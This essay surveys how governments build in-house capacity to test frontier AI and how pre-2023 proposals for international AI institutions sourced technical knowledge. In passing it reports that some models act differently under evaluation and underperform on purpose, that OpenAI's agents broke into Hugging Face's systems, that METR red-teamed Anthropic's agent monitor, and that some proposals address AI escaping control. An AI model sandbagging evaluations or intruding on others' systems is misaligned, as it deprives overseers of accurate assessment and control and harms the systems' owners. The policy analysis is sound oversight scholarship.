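# Government technical capacity in proposals for international AI institutions, before and after 2023

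## What does it mean for a government to have its own capacity to test AI?

In AI policy, in-house technical capacity means the staff, computing resources and tools inside a government that let it examine AI systems itself and judge what others report about them. Outside expertise, by contrast, is technical knowledge that a government gets from academics, companies, contractors, non-profit organisations or expert panels. The UK is the clearest early case of a government building in-house capacity for advanced AI. In April 2023 it announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up a smaller counterpart, which has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025.

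A government's capacity to test AI matters to international institutions because of verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. If a treaty forbids the release of AI models that can carry out a cyberattack, someone has to find out whether a particular model can. That person may work for a ministry, a university, an AI company or an international agency, and each employer offers different access to the model and a different reason to trust the answer.

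### Models, evaluations and access

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and code or producing images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how it behaves under set conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these capabilities and propensities. A model that refuses to write code for a break-in may still be able to write it, so a tester who records only refusals measures the developer's safeguards rather than what the model can do. UK AISI measures cyber capability with tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. In late 2023, models completed 9% of its apprentice-level tasks, which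 are meant for someone with under a year's experience. UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the figure at 50%. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience.

A model that succeeds on such a test has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too, since the tester may not have found the way to draw it out. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), evaluations cannot prove that a capability is absent. Newer models have made the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability under evaluation. This is a problem for pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, which is meant to catch what would otherwise surface in use.

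How much a tester can draw out also depends on model access, meaning what the developer lets the tester use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three depths, with terms familiar from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024):

- With black-box access the tester sends requests and reads the replies. The tester need not be stuck with the public product: the developer may supply a version without refusal training, or switch off the filters that screen requests and replies.
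- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. It may also let the tester train the model further on data of the tester's choosing.
- White-box access opens the whole system, so that the tester can read and alter the model's internal states as it works. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying this on a closed commercial model.

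The length of testers' access to a model matters as much as the depth of that access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so little time, testers can run the tests they already have but can seldom design new ones, so a government has good reason to prepare some before the model arrives.

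In 2026 a closer form of access appeared. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. One staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they could not query the model involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records an academic consensus that deeper access helps, and a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and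 those in use.

### Four ways to find out

Take a question that a minister might well ask. Can a given model help an unskilled person break into a computer network?

The government can convene experts to review what is already known. Bengio and colleagues did this on a large scale, with over 100 contributors and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises their February 2026 conclusion that AI systems could help at many steps of an attack, from picking targets to writing malicious code, but could not reliably carry out a long attack without a person. Such a panel runs no tests itself and relies on the studies that others chose to do and publish. Its conclusions also concern AI systems in general, while the minister asked about one model.

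A government can read the developer's own report. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon tested the model on public cybersecurity question sets and forty public "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden string. It measured the share the model solved in a single response and compared this with the previous model's share. It also ran studies with human experts. The results are informative, but Amazon chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as safe, and a real attacker would not stop at one response. The reader also has to trust that the developer tried hard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a developer might not: it could make minimal effort to bring out dangerous abilities, give outside testers weaker versions, skip relevant tests or leave key results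 unreported.

A government can pay a third-party evaluator, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government, to test models. AISI did this to answer almost exactly the minister's question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks, half of them with AI tools and half without. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically trained people. On the harder ones, almost everybody failed, with or without AI.

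RAND published that result on 28 May 2026. On 25 June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model act on a computer by itself, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It ran models current in April, and the prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. The trial tested real novices using chatbots, whereas in the follow-up the researchers did the prompting, so the conclusion that a novice could do the same is an inference from how little the researchers had to contribute. That inference is fairly safe, and it overturned the practical lesson of the trial within a month of the trial's publication.

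A government can also test AI with its own staff. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks, one for a 32-step attack on a company and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute tested seven models from an eighteen-month period on them. Models performed better the more computing they could use on an attempt, and the testers saw no plateau, so a test that uses little computing understates what a determined attacker could achieve. Because AISI keeps its tests, it can also compare new models with old ones. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models were well above both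 trends.

But AISI's simulated networks involve no novice and no defenders, so they show only what a model does alone. AISI had to turn to RAND for the part of the question about novices.

| | Convened experts | Developer's report | Commissioned tester | Government staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The researchers whose studies the panel reads | The developer | The government sets the question; the tester largely shapes the design | The government team |
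| Who runs it | Nobody runs a new one | The developer | The tester | The team, with whatever access the developer grants |
| Who can interpret the result | The panel; officials get a summary | The developer, and others as far as the published method allows | The tester, and officials skilled enough to question it | The team |
| Who keeps the tools | The original researchers | The developer | The tester, unless the contract provides otherwise | The government |
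| What the government cannot know | How an unpublished or untested model performs | Which tests the developer skipped, and how hard it tried | How the next model performs, until it pays again | What its tests failed to draw out, and models it never sees |

In practice, institutions mix these routes. AISI runs some tests itself, buys others, and supplies part of the secretariat for the expert report that Bengio chairs. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) expected government actors to make the core decisions and set research directions, while a mixture of government staff and third parties did the work. In-house capacity is therefore a matter of degree. A government has it to the extent that its own staff could have run a test, or could at least tell whether someone else ran it well.

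### Why buying a test takes skill

Information asymmetry means that a developer knows much more about its system than the government overseeing it. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this private, partly for reasons that Bengio and colleagues accept as legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property. Access to the model alone would not close the gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), on legal disputes over AI, lists seven sources of asymmetry, including expertise and infrastructure as well as the model and the data. A ministry that received a complete copy of a frontier model but had nobody who could run it would know no more than before. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, adds that developers are still learning what their own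 systems can do, so they cannot yet disclose some of what a government wants to know.

Even a government that means to buy all its testing needs some skill of its own. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. A government can contract out the first two without much harm, but the third is harder to hand over. An official who receives the first RAND study might read "no significant uplift" as reassurance. A colleague who knew the field would ask which models the participants used, and how. They used 2025 chatbots, half of those with AI access had requests refused, and a newer kind of tool no longer needed the participant to do much. The study reports all of this, but a reader needs some knowledge of the field to see that it matters.

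Licensing private testers raises the same difficulty. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets a state agency designate private bodies that assess AI systems as independent verification organisations, if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The agency needs staff who can judge whether applicants meet these criteria. The testing market is not very independent so far. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier companies largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read.

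How much skill a government needs is less clear. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and found that public bodies were more deeply involved where the potential harm was great, the risk uncertain and the information sensitive. For AI, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests and leave most other audits to private firms under public oversight. They roughly estimated that this might require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU. Their study did not measure whether these industries divided the work successfully. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues for evaluation practice inside government, but concedes that the most advanced work will always happen in the companies and that a stronger regulator can abuse its strength.

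Governments also have few people to hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that non-profits and government institutes together probably have only a few hundred full-time staff who specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Even a skilled team can examine only what it has the power to access, and AISI has no statutory basis. Companies also run unreleased models internally, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what they can do.

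### National testers and international staff

AISI's testers work for the British government, whereas inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, work for the agency itself. In 2024 several national bodies formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, to coordinate evaluations and run joint tests, but the testers still work for their own governments. The national bodies also have very unequal resources. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI has substantially less. A state with no testers could have a right to an international agency's findings, but a network gives it only what the members choose to share. A rival state also has little reason to trust AISI's findings. Experts whom governments nominate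 to a panel are a third arrangement, since they give advice and then return home.

Two historical claims depend on distinguishing these arrangements. The first is that designs for AI treaties and international agencies from before 2023 relied on outsiders, meaning expert panels, industry and other stakeholders, for technical knowledge. The second is that the plans of 2023 centred on testers inside government. Either could be wrong. An early proposal for an agency with its own technical staff, or for governments to measure AI themselves, would count against the first claim. A proposal that did not specify the source of its technical knowledge would not confirm it, because leaving the source unstated is not a decision to rely on outsiders.

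*National Institutions for AI Safety*, a November 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported new bodies in the UK, the United States and Singapore to evaluate threats from AI. The British one came closest to a team of government testers. The American institute was to help develop standards and provide testing environments, but Congress had not yet funded it. Singapore's was a "sandbox" that brought companies, academics and non-profits together to do the evaluating. The UK's AI safety summit that month also created an international panel of experts to summarise the science.

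## Where did international proposals before 2023 expect technical knowledge to come from?

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), has the fullest list of early proposals. It sorts 49 proposals for new international AI bodies by function into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and benefit sharing. Six of the proposals, published between 2013 and 2021, are specific enough to compare in testing the claim that early designs relied on outsiders for technical knowledge.

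Maas and Villalobos distinguish several approaches to governing AI across borders, but review only those that create new international institutions. New domestic bodies belong to a different approach, in which a country regulates at home and the effects spill over to others. The review mentions two American suggestions of this kind, an AI Control Council and a National Algorithms Safety Board, but does not discuss them further. Its list of 49 would therefore leave out a proposal that a government should hire its own testers, such as Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 case for government monitoring of AI.

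Maas and Villalobos did not ask who would staff the institutions either. The design questions they leave open are about centralisation, formality, voting and how mandates are updated. They also found that most proposals were vague and did not develop the attributes an institution would need. This is another reason not to assume that an author who doesn't mention staffing had decided to rely on outsiders.

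Three questions apply to each proposal: who supplies the technical knowledge, whether anybody inspects or tests AI systems, and what the author says about the member states' capacity.

### A treaty run by experts

*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson, 2013) proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson thought that only bioengineering could already cause a global catastrophe, and that AI would become dangerous later if machines far more intelligent than people appeared. His detailed provisions therefore suit virus laboratories better than software companies.

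The treaty would give a body of experts regulatory power over these technologies in every member state. Wilson's model was the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the tools he listed include permits, reporting duties, laboratory safety rules and bans. The experts would start from existing data. If the data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, states would have to regulate the technology or temporarily prohibit it, and its proponents could be required to rebut the concern before continuing. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the experts could still prescribe low-cost precautions against the worst case. His example for AI is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controls weapons.

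Scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society would sit on this body. Wilson wanted specialist qualifications to be mandatory and expected the officials, too, to have expertise in at least one of the technologies, so he thought governments could have technical knowledge of their own. He distrusted researchers' assessments of the risks of their own work, arguing that profit, ambition and rivalry can bias these assessments, whether or not the researchers intend it. His example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European physics laboratory CERN. CERN's scientists found no significant risk in running it, other experts thought there was some, and outsiders tried to impose oversight but failed.

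The same worry now applies to AI developers who evaluate their own models. Wilson proposed better judges of the evidence but said much less about how to get new evidence. States and companies would have a duty to report, and the experts would assess the reports. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register internationally, announce regulated activities in advance and open their records to international inspectors. Their security would also be inspected regularly, though Wilson did not say by whom. An inspector under this treaty might find that an AI laboratory had a weak firewall, but would learn what the laboratory's system could do only if the records showed it.

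Wilson suggested that the treaty could bring technical knowledge into the state by requiring countries to set up "science courts", preferably with scientifically literate lawyers as judges. He thought that ordinary judges cannot weigh remote scientific risks and that the experts who advise them often have a stake in the outcome. As an alternative, he proposed a single international court.

Wilson argued that because the number of dangerous laboratories was growing fast, states should limit them to as many as regulators could effectively oversee. Most writers on regulation instead ask how to expand the regulator to match the industry. Wilson's limit only works if regulators can count the dangerous sites, which was already doubtful for his main example, since he also reported that amateurs could order synthetic DNA online for a few thousand dollars.

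In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered possible hosts for such a treaty, from the UN General Assembly to the World Health Organization. They leaned towards a new body in which non-governmental organisations, experts and other stakeholders would be closely involved. They noted that some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, but treated this as an obstacle to getting a treaty signed. The ways they listed to overcome it were political, such as relentless campaigning or an imminent threat.

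### Soft law for regulators who lack expertise

In 2018, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a "global watchdog agency" to track programmes aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. According to Maas and Villalobos, the agency would have lawful authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also proposed a Benevolent AGI Treaty, which would make the development of AGI a shared humanitarian objective under a special UN agency. The watchdog would need people who could recognise an AGI programme. Maas and Villalobos summarise its powers but not its staffing, so their account does not specify whether those people would be employees, seconded officials or outside experts.

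*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would begin as a forum for discussion and a setter of standards, with no power to halt anything. People from the public sector, industry and universities would pool their expertise there to help policymakers regulate a new and complex field. Of the six authors, only Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Goldsmith, a computer scientist, argue at length about how much an international body should demand of states that understand little of the technology.

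Erdélyi and Goldsmith base their argument on the distinction between hard and soft law in the theory of international law. Hard law consists of binding, precise obligations that a third party interprets and enforces. Soft law, such as a non-binding guideline, relaxes at least one of these features. Drawing on earlier scholars, they set out six trade-offs between the two and asked which side AI falls on in each.

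Erdélyi and Goldsmith first consider the trade-off between binding commitment and flexibility. They expected violations of AI rules to be hard to detect, because keeping up with the technology takes considerable expertise and capacity, "presumably exceeding especially weaker countries' capabilities". In the theory they borrow, this difficulty is a reason for states to prefer hard law, which binds them. But the difference in capabilities also creates a severe imbalance of power between states, which is a reason to prefer soft law, because it gives weak states some protection from the pressure of strong ones. Erdélyi and Goldsmith favoured soft law for a different reason. Nobody could yet foresee what AI would change or which problems it would raise, and the countries involved disagreed deeply, so states needed room to learn about the subject and find common ground before binding themselves.

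The other trade-offs come out the same way, sometimes against the authors' own inclination:

- On delegating authority, they found it hard to escape the conclusion that a strong organisation, with powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce, would suit AI better. They set it aside because states would not agree to it while the organisation's purpose, membership and direction remained unclear.
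- On information, they expected states to guard what they knew about a technology of such importance. Binding rules would later require more openness, since otherwise nobody could ensure compliance.
- On cost, they wanted a quick response to unregulated applications, and informal arrangements are quicker to make. A sturdier framework had merit later, once there was enough expertise and consensus to judge the options.
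- On administration and on uncertainty, they thought that a small organisation with loose rules would cope better at the start.

The organisation should begin informally, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and move to binding rules later if states want them. It should regularly hold large consultations with industry, academia and the public sector.

In their 2020 revision of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith wrote that modern regulators "generally lack both expertise and resources" to manage complex fields by themselves, and that AI makes both shortages worse. Drawing on regulatory theory, they argued that no single party, including the state, has enough knowledge or power to regulate alone, and that the state, companies and civil society produce regulation jointly. They expected stakeholders to contribute knowledge and get an early say in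 the rules, which would then reflect more people's preferences and win wider acceptance. They called an inclusive approach "the only way" to ensure that the necessary expertise was available, and also left room for self-regulatory organisations.

According to the paper, companies move fast but do not necessarily have the public interest at heart. Governments ideally do, but they have less money than the private sector, often lack expertise, and are frequently overwhelmed when they have to assess a new technology. Both versions of the paper criticise court decisions that show a complete lack of technological understanding, and both call for policymakers to know more about AI. The remedies they develop are consultation, clearer communication and greater honesty about the limits of one's own knowledge. Neither version mentions that a government could hire people to examine AI systems.

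Erdélyi and Goldsmith's reasoning is sound for the opening phase. A non-binding guideline creates no violations to detect, so a state that cannot detect them loses little. The applications they had in mind were also too diverse for any single team to know them all, ranging from self-driving cars and medical diagnosis to predictive policing. But they expected "powerful collective oversight and enforcement mechanisms" to become indispensable in the long run, and those would require the ability to detect violations, which weaker states lack. They expected states to acquire information and expertise gradually by working together under soft law. However, consultation passes on only what the participants know and are willing to share, so it can help them write a sensible standard but is a poor way to find out whether one of them is breaking it.

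Erdélyi and Goldsmith also reported a practical weakness in relying on outsiders. Many public and private groups had recruited people to work on AI policy without clear aims or coordination, and little action had followed. Enthusiasm was already falling in some of these groups, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected it to fall further as excitement about AI waned. That excitement did not wane, but a government that depends on volunteers for technical knowledge can still lose that knowledge if they lose interest.

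By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith no longer insisted on a new organisation, because several existing initiatives might take on the role. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had opened an AI Policy Observatory that February. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was drafting standards on AI ethics, and Dubai hosted an annual roundtable. All of them relied on mixtures of officials, companies and academics. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also saw a similar idea in Marchant and Wallach's proposal for governance coordinating committees, which would be national or international depending on the issue. A further version of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal appeared in 2022. Maas and Villalobos quote wording from the proposal that is in neither earlier text, but it takes the same position, with little formality at first and soft law to help national policymakers.

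### A panel to measure AI and an organisation to build it

The Global Partnership on AI, another initiative on Erdélyi and Goldsmith's list, began as a more definite plan. In 2018 France and Canada announced it as an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the state of climate science for governments. Its founding members launched it under its new name in June 2020, with a secretariat at the OECD in Paris. Experts would take part in working groups on themes such as responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

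Observers at the time disagreed about the purpose of the Global Partnership on AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith found little clarity about its structure or mandate. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, thought its link with the OECD and emphasis on human rights had more to do with a wish to exclude China than with efficient management. The United States had first refused to join because it feared the effect on business, but changed its mind to counter China's approach to AI. On either account, the partnership would convene experts, and none of the themes Chesterman lists involves testing AI systems.

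Maas and Villalobos collect several reasons to doubt that the climate model suits AI at all. The IPCC came after almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments, and research on AI risks has no comparable history. Climate scientists also have rich data, whereas researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need. A panel that works from published research would be limited by these gaps.

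In 2019, Kemp, Cihon, Maas and other researchers at Cambridge and Oxford submitted *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* to a panel of the UN Secretary-General. The submission came closer than the other proposals to asking for measurement, describing "a dire need for measuring and forecasting the progress and impacts of AI systems". It proposed an intergovernmental panel that would examine the future capabilities of AI across cognitive domains and economic tasks, take stock of how institutions use algorithms in decisions, and study effects such as those on employment. This intergovernmental panel would publish an assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between.

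The submission says very little about who would do the measuring. Kemp and colleagues welcomed the French and Canadian panel but added that how it draws on expertise and gets information "needs careful design". They were right to raise this but did not pursue it. The submission would have allowed their panel either to commission its own tests or only to summarise published ones. In either case, access would have been the harder part, because without some right to information from developers, the panel could measure only what they chose to publish.

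Elsewhere in the submission, Kemp and colleagues proposed an international body with its own technical staff, a UN AI Research Organisation. Governments would pool money to fund it, and it would build AI in the public interest, for instance to help meet the UN's development goals. Its secondary task would be basic research on improving AI techniques, in the safest possible environment. The stated aim was to channel talent into cooperative projects. People who can build such systems could probably learn to test those built by others, so governments might have been able to draw on the organisation's expertise. That is an inference, though, and Kemp and colleagues did not give the organisation the task of examining companies' systems.

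The third component that Kemp and colleagues proposed was a coordinator that would align scattered international rules on AI and encourage treaties on neglected subjects, much as the UN Environment Programme has done for the environment. They recommended giving votes in the regime to stakeholder groups as well as states, as in the International Labour Organization. Outsiders would then share in the decisions, which goes further than the consultations Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommended in 2018. Kemp and colleagues do not discuss governments' own ability to examine AI.

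### Agencies on the nuclear model

In 2019 Nindler proposed an International Enforcement Agency to support and implement a treaty on safe AI research and development. According to Maas and Villalobos, he pointed to the inspection regime of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to the organisation that prepares for the treaty banning nuclear tests. The IAEA employs its own inspectors, so a proposal modelled on it might be expected to discuss inspectors for AI. Nindler's agency would draft safety protocols and measures, and in extreme cases the UN Security Council could authorise force to support it. He also adapted the mission statement in the IAEA's statute, which commits it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to the world's peace, health and prosperity, by replacing atomic energy with artificial intelligence.

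Nindler's borrowing shows how directly he worked from the nuclear precedent, but it does not provide an AI counterpart to a nuclear inspector's measurement. Maas and Villalobos's summary covers his proposed agency's mission and sanctions but not who would inspect or what they would look for, so his view on those points cannot be determined from it.

Chesterman developed the nuclear model further in 2021. He thought that a global problem needs legal force and an ambition to include everyone, and that proposals to start with a loose organisation, such as Erdélyi and Goldsmith's, lacked both. He defined regulation as public control, which requires states, but he wanted industry to develop many of the ordinary standards because best practice evolves faster than legislators can write laws. His hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency would uphold a few red lines. The main one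 is a ban on weaponising AI, which for him covers both autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping control altogether.

Another red line would require states to prevent the deployment of any AI system that nobody can trace to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman considered a register of AI systems but rejected it as unworkable at scale, since it might cover every computer program. The nuclear precedent was also discouraging, as states had resisted an IAEA database of nuclear materials for fear of exposing commercial information or being held responsible if terrorists used their material. That experience also counts against Wilson's proposal for international registration of laboratories. Chesterman preferred that systems identify themselves, for example through a digital signature in their code, with a ban on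 removing it.

Because clever offenders would get round such rules, Chesterman added that the regime would need "a forensic capability to identify those responsible for 'rogue' AI systems". He did not firmly say that the forensic experts would work for the agency, although this sounds like in-house technical capacity and Maas and Villalobos list it among the agency's functions. He called the task "challenging — perhaps impossible" and went straight on to a more modest one for the agency, gathering and sharing information about rogue systems, as the IAEA does with its database of illicit trafficking.

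Those experts would also start with a system that had already caused trouble and try to find out who made it, whereas a model evaluation starts with a known developer and tests what the system can do. The only research Chesterman cited on tracing a system's maker is about identifying programmers from the style of small fragments of their code. His red line against uncontainable AI seems to call for an evaluation, since somebody has to decide whether a given system poses a real risk of escaping control. He suggested that states agree on the principle of control and periodically review progress towards general AI, but he described no procedure for examining a system. The agency would also set safety standards over time and serve as a point of contact in emergencies. He did not assume that states would be candid in an emergency, and he recalled how the Soviet Union first responded to the Chernobyl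 disaster.

Chesterman wanted his proposed agency to be an expert body, with additional mechanisms to involve industry, academia and activists. These groups would add legitimacy and relevance, but the agency's authority would come from states. He noted that the IAEA, with around 2,500 staff and a budget of 700 million dollars, is less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department and ultimately depends on its members' behaviour.

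Chesterman wrote that national agencies may develop expertise in their subject, but that the public sector struggles to keep up with the private sector, in technology regulation as in securities and competition law. At the national level, he also proposed an AI ombudsperson, an independent official who would look for harms that existing institutions miss and could demand cooperation and see confidential documents. Of everything in the six proposals, this comes closest to a national office with a right to look inside a company, though Chesterman did not mention the official running the AI systems.

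### The proposals side by side

In the table, the entries for Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy and for Nindler follow the summaries by Maas and Villalobos.

| Proposal | Who supplies technical knowledge | Who inspects or tests | Capacity of member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 2013 | An international body of qualified experts, who weigh reports from states and industry | International inspectors read laboratories' records; no tests of AI systems | States cap dangerous laboratories at the number regulators can oversee |
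| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018 | Not in the summary | A watchdog tracks AGI programmes and can halt unlawful ones | Not in the summary |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018, revised 2020 and 2022 | Stakeholders from the public sector, industry and academia | Nobody at first; stronger oversight perhaps later | Regulators lack expertise and resources; weaker states could not detect violations |
| Kemp and colleagues, 2019 | An expert panel, by means still to be designed; the staff of a UN research organisation | The panel measures and forecasts AI in general; no tests of companies' systems | No discussion of governments' ability to examine AI |
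| Nindler, 2019 | Not in the summary | An enforcement agency that follows the example of nuclear inspection | Not in the summary |
| Chesterman, 2021 | Industry for ordinary standards; an expert agency, with outsiders involved, for red lines | A forensic capability to trace rogue systems, if it is possible at all | The public sector struggles to match private expertise |

Only Erdélyi and Goldsmith give reasons why governments should rely on outside expertise. Marchant and Wallach may do so too, judging by the resemblance Erdélyi and Goldsmith saw to their own proposal. Chesterman also wanted outsiders involved, but he justified this by legitimacy and relevance rather than by arguing that governments could not acquire the knowledge themselves.

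Wilson, Kemp and colleagues, and Chesterman would all place people with technical knowledge inside an international body. Wilson's experts would regulate AI, the staff of Kemp and colleagues' UN research organisation would build it, and Chesterman's agency would collect information and set standards. Other proposals in the review would also have international staff build AI, such as Slusallek's "CERN for AI", a collaborative project to speed up the development and use of AI for everybody's benefit. Whitfield wanted a global authority to inspect AI, particularly military AI, and a separate intergovernmental panel to give scientific and technical advice. None of these proposals simply left technical matters to companies and academics.

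Kemp and colleagues recognised the question of how a panel would get its knowledge but left it to others. Wilson did not say who would inspect laboratories' security, although he was specific about almost everything else. The agencies proposed by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy and by Nindler have the strongest powers, but a summary of those powers is not enough to show whether the proposals said where technical knowledge would come from, so they should not count as evidence for either side.

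The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about outsiders, namely that Wilson, Erdélyi and Goldsmith, Kemp and colleagues, and Chesterman did not ask national governments to employ people to test AI systems. Wilson's science courts and technically qualified officials are partial steps towards this, as is Chesterman's ombudsperson. Four proposals are a small sample, and a list that leaves out domestic institutions is the wrong place to look for national testers. The texts only hint at why they did not ask for this.

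Governments need technical knowledge even when an international body has its own experts. Wilson's treaty would let a majority of states, or two thirds of them, overrule the body of experts. A government without anyone who understood the technology would have to vote on trust or for political reasons. Chesterman noted that the same problem had developed at the IAEA. States supervise the agency through a Board of Governors, which evaluates whether members comply with its statute. In the early years, the heads of national nuclear agencies sat on the Board. Over time, they gave way to diplomats, who cared more about non-proliferation and budgets.

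## Did anyone before 2023 ask governments to measure AI themselves?

At least one paper before 2023 asked governments to measure AI themselves, though it concerned national policy rather than treaties. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own means of measuring AI systems and tracking them over time. Since 2014, American authors had been asking for something weaker, namely technically trained people who could advise the rest of government. Clark had earlier helped write a proposal that left most of the technical work to private companies.

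### Engineers who advise

When Toyota owners alleged that their cars had accelerated on their own, the American road-safety regulator found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Other experts suspected the software, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The regulator lacked the expertise, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a Brookings Institution paper, Calo (2014) thought that relying on NASA could not work in the long run, because far more complex software was coming and NASA had other responsibilities.

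Calo, a law professor, collected cases in which a lack of expertise had led to bad policy. Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered cars already on sale with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to replace the definition. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years considering radios that choose their own frequency and power. Technologists at Berkeley and Microsoft said that safeguards against interference were feasible, while the Navy and companies that already held frequencies could reply that the risk was too high. Calo asked how the commission was supposed to judge between them. A government faces the same difficulty when an AI developer reports on its own model, except that the commission could at least compare the claims of two interested parties.

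Calo proposed a small federal body with a handful of engineers and computer scientists, alongside experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring interested groups together and submit briefs in court cases centred on complex software. It would not enforce anything, because Calo thought a general enforcement regime would be highly undesirable so early in the technology's life. He did not list testing among its tasks. Its engineers could have told the road-safety regulator what to ask Toyota, and perhaps whether the answer made sense, but a body of that size would still have needed NASA to examine the code.

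Calo also considered whether existing institutions could do the job, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and standards. He conceded that NIST could serve as a store of knowledge about complex software, but thought it would be odd for a body that advises on standards to become a general adviser to everyone. He did not mention that NIST also tests software, which turned out to be the more useful precedent.

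Two other publications, both from 2016, called for better-informed policy in general terms. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage and Bryson, argued that AI policy already existed as a patchwork and should become better informed. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a Stanford study panel report by Stone, Brooks and colleagues, called for policies that "generate and transfer expertise" rather than simply more or stricter regulation. Neither amounts to a request that governments measure AI, because officials can become better informed without running tests.

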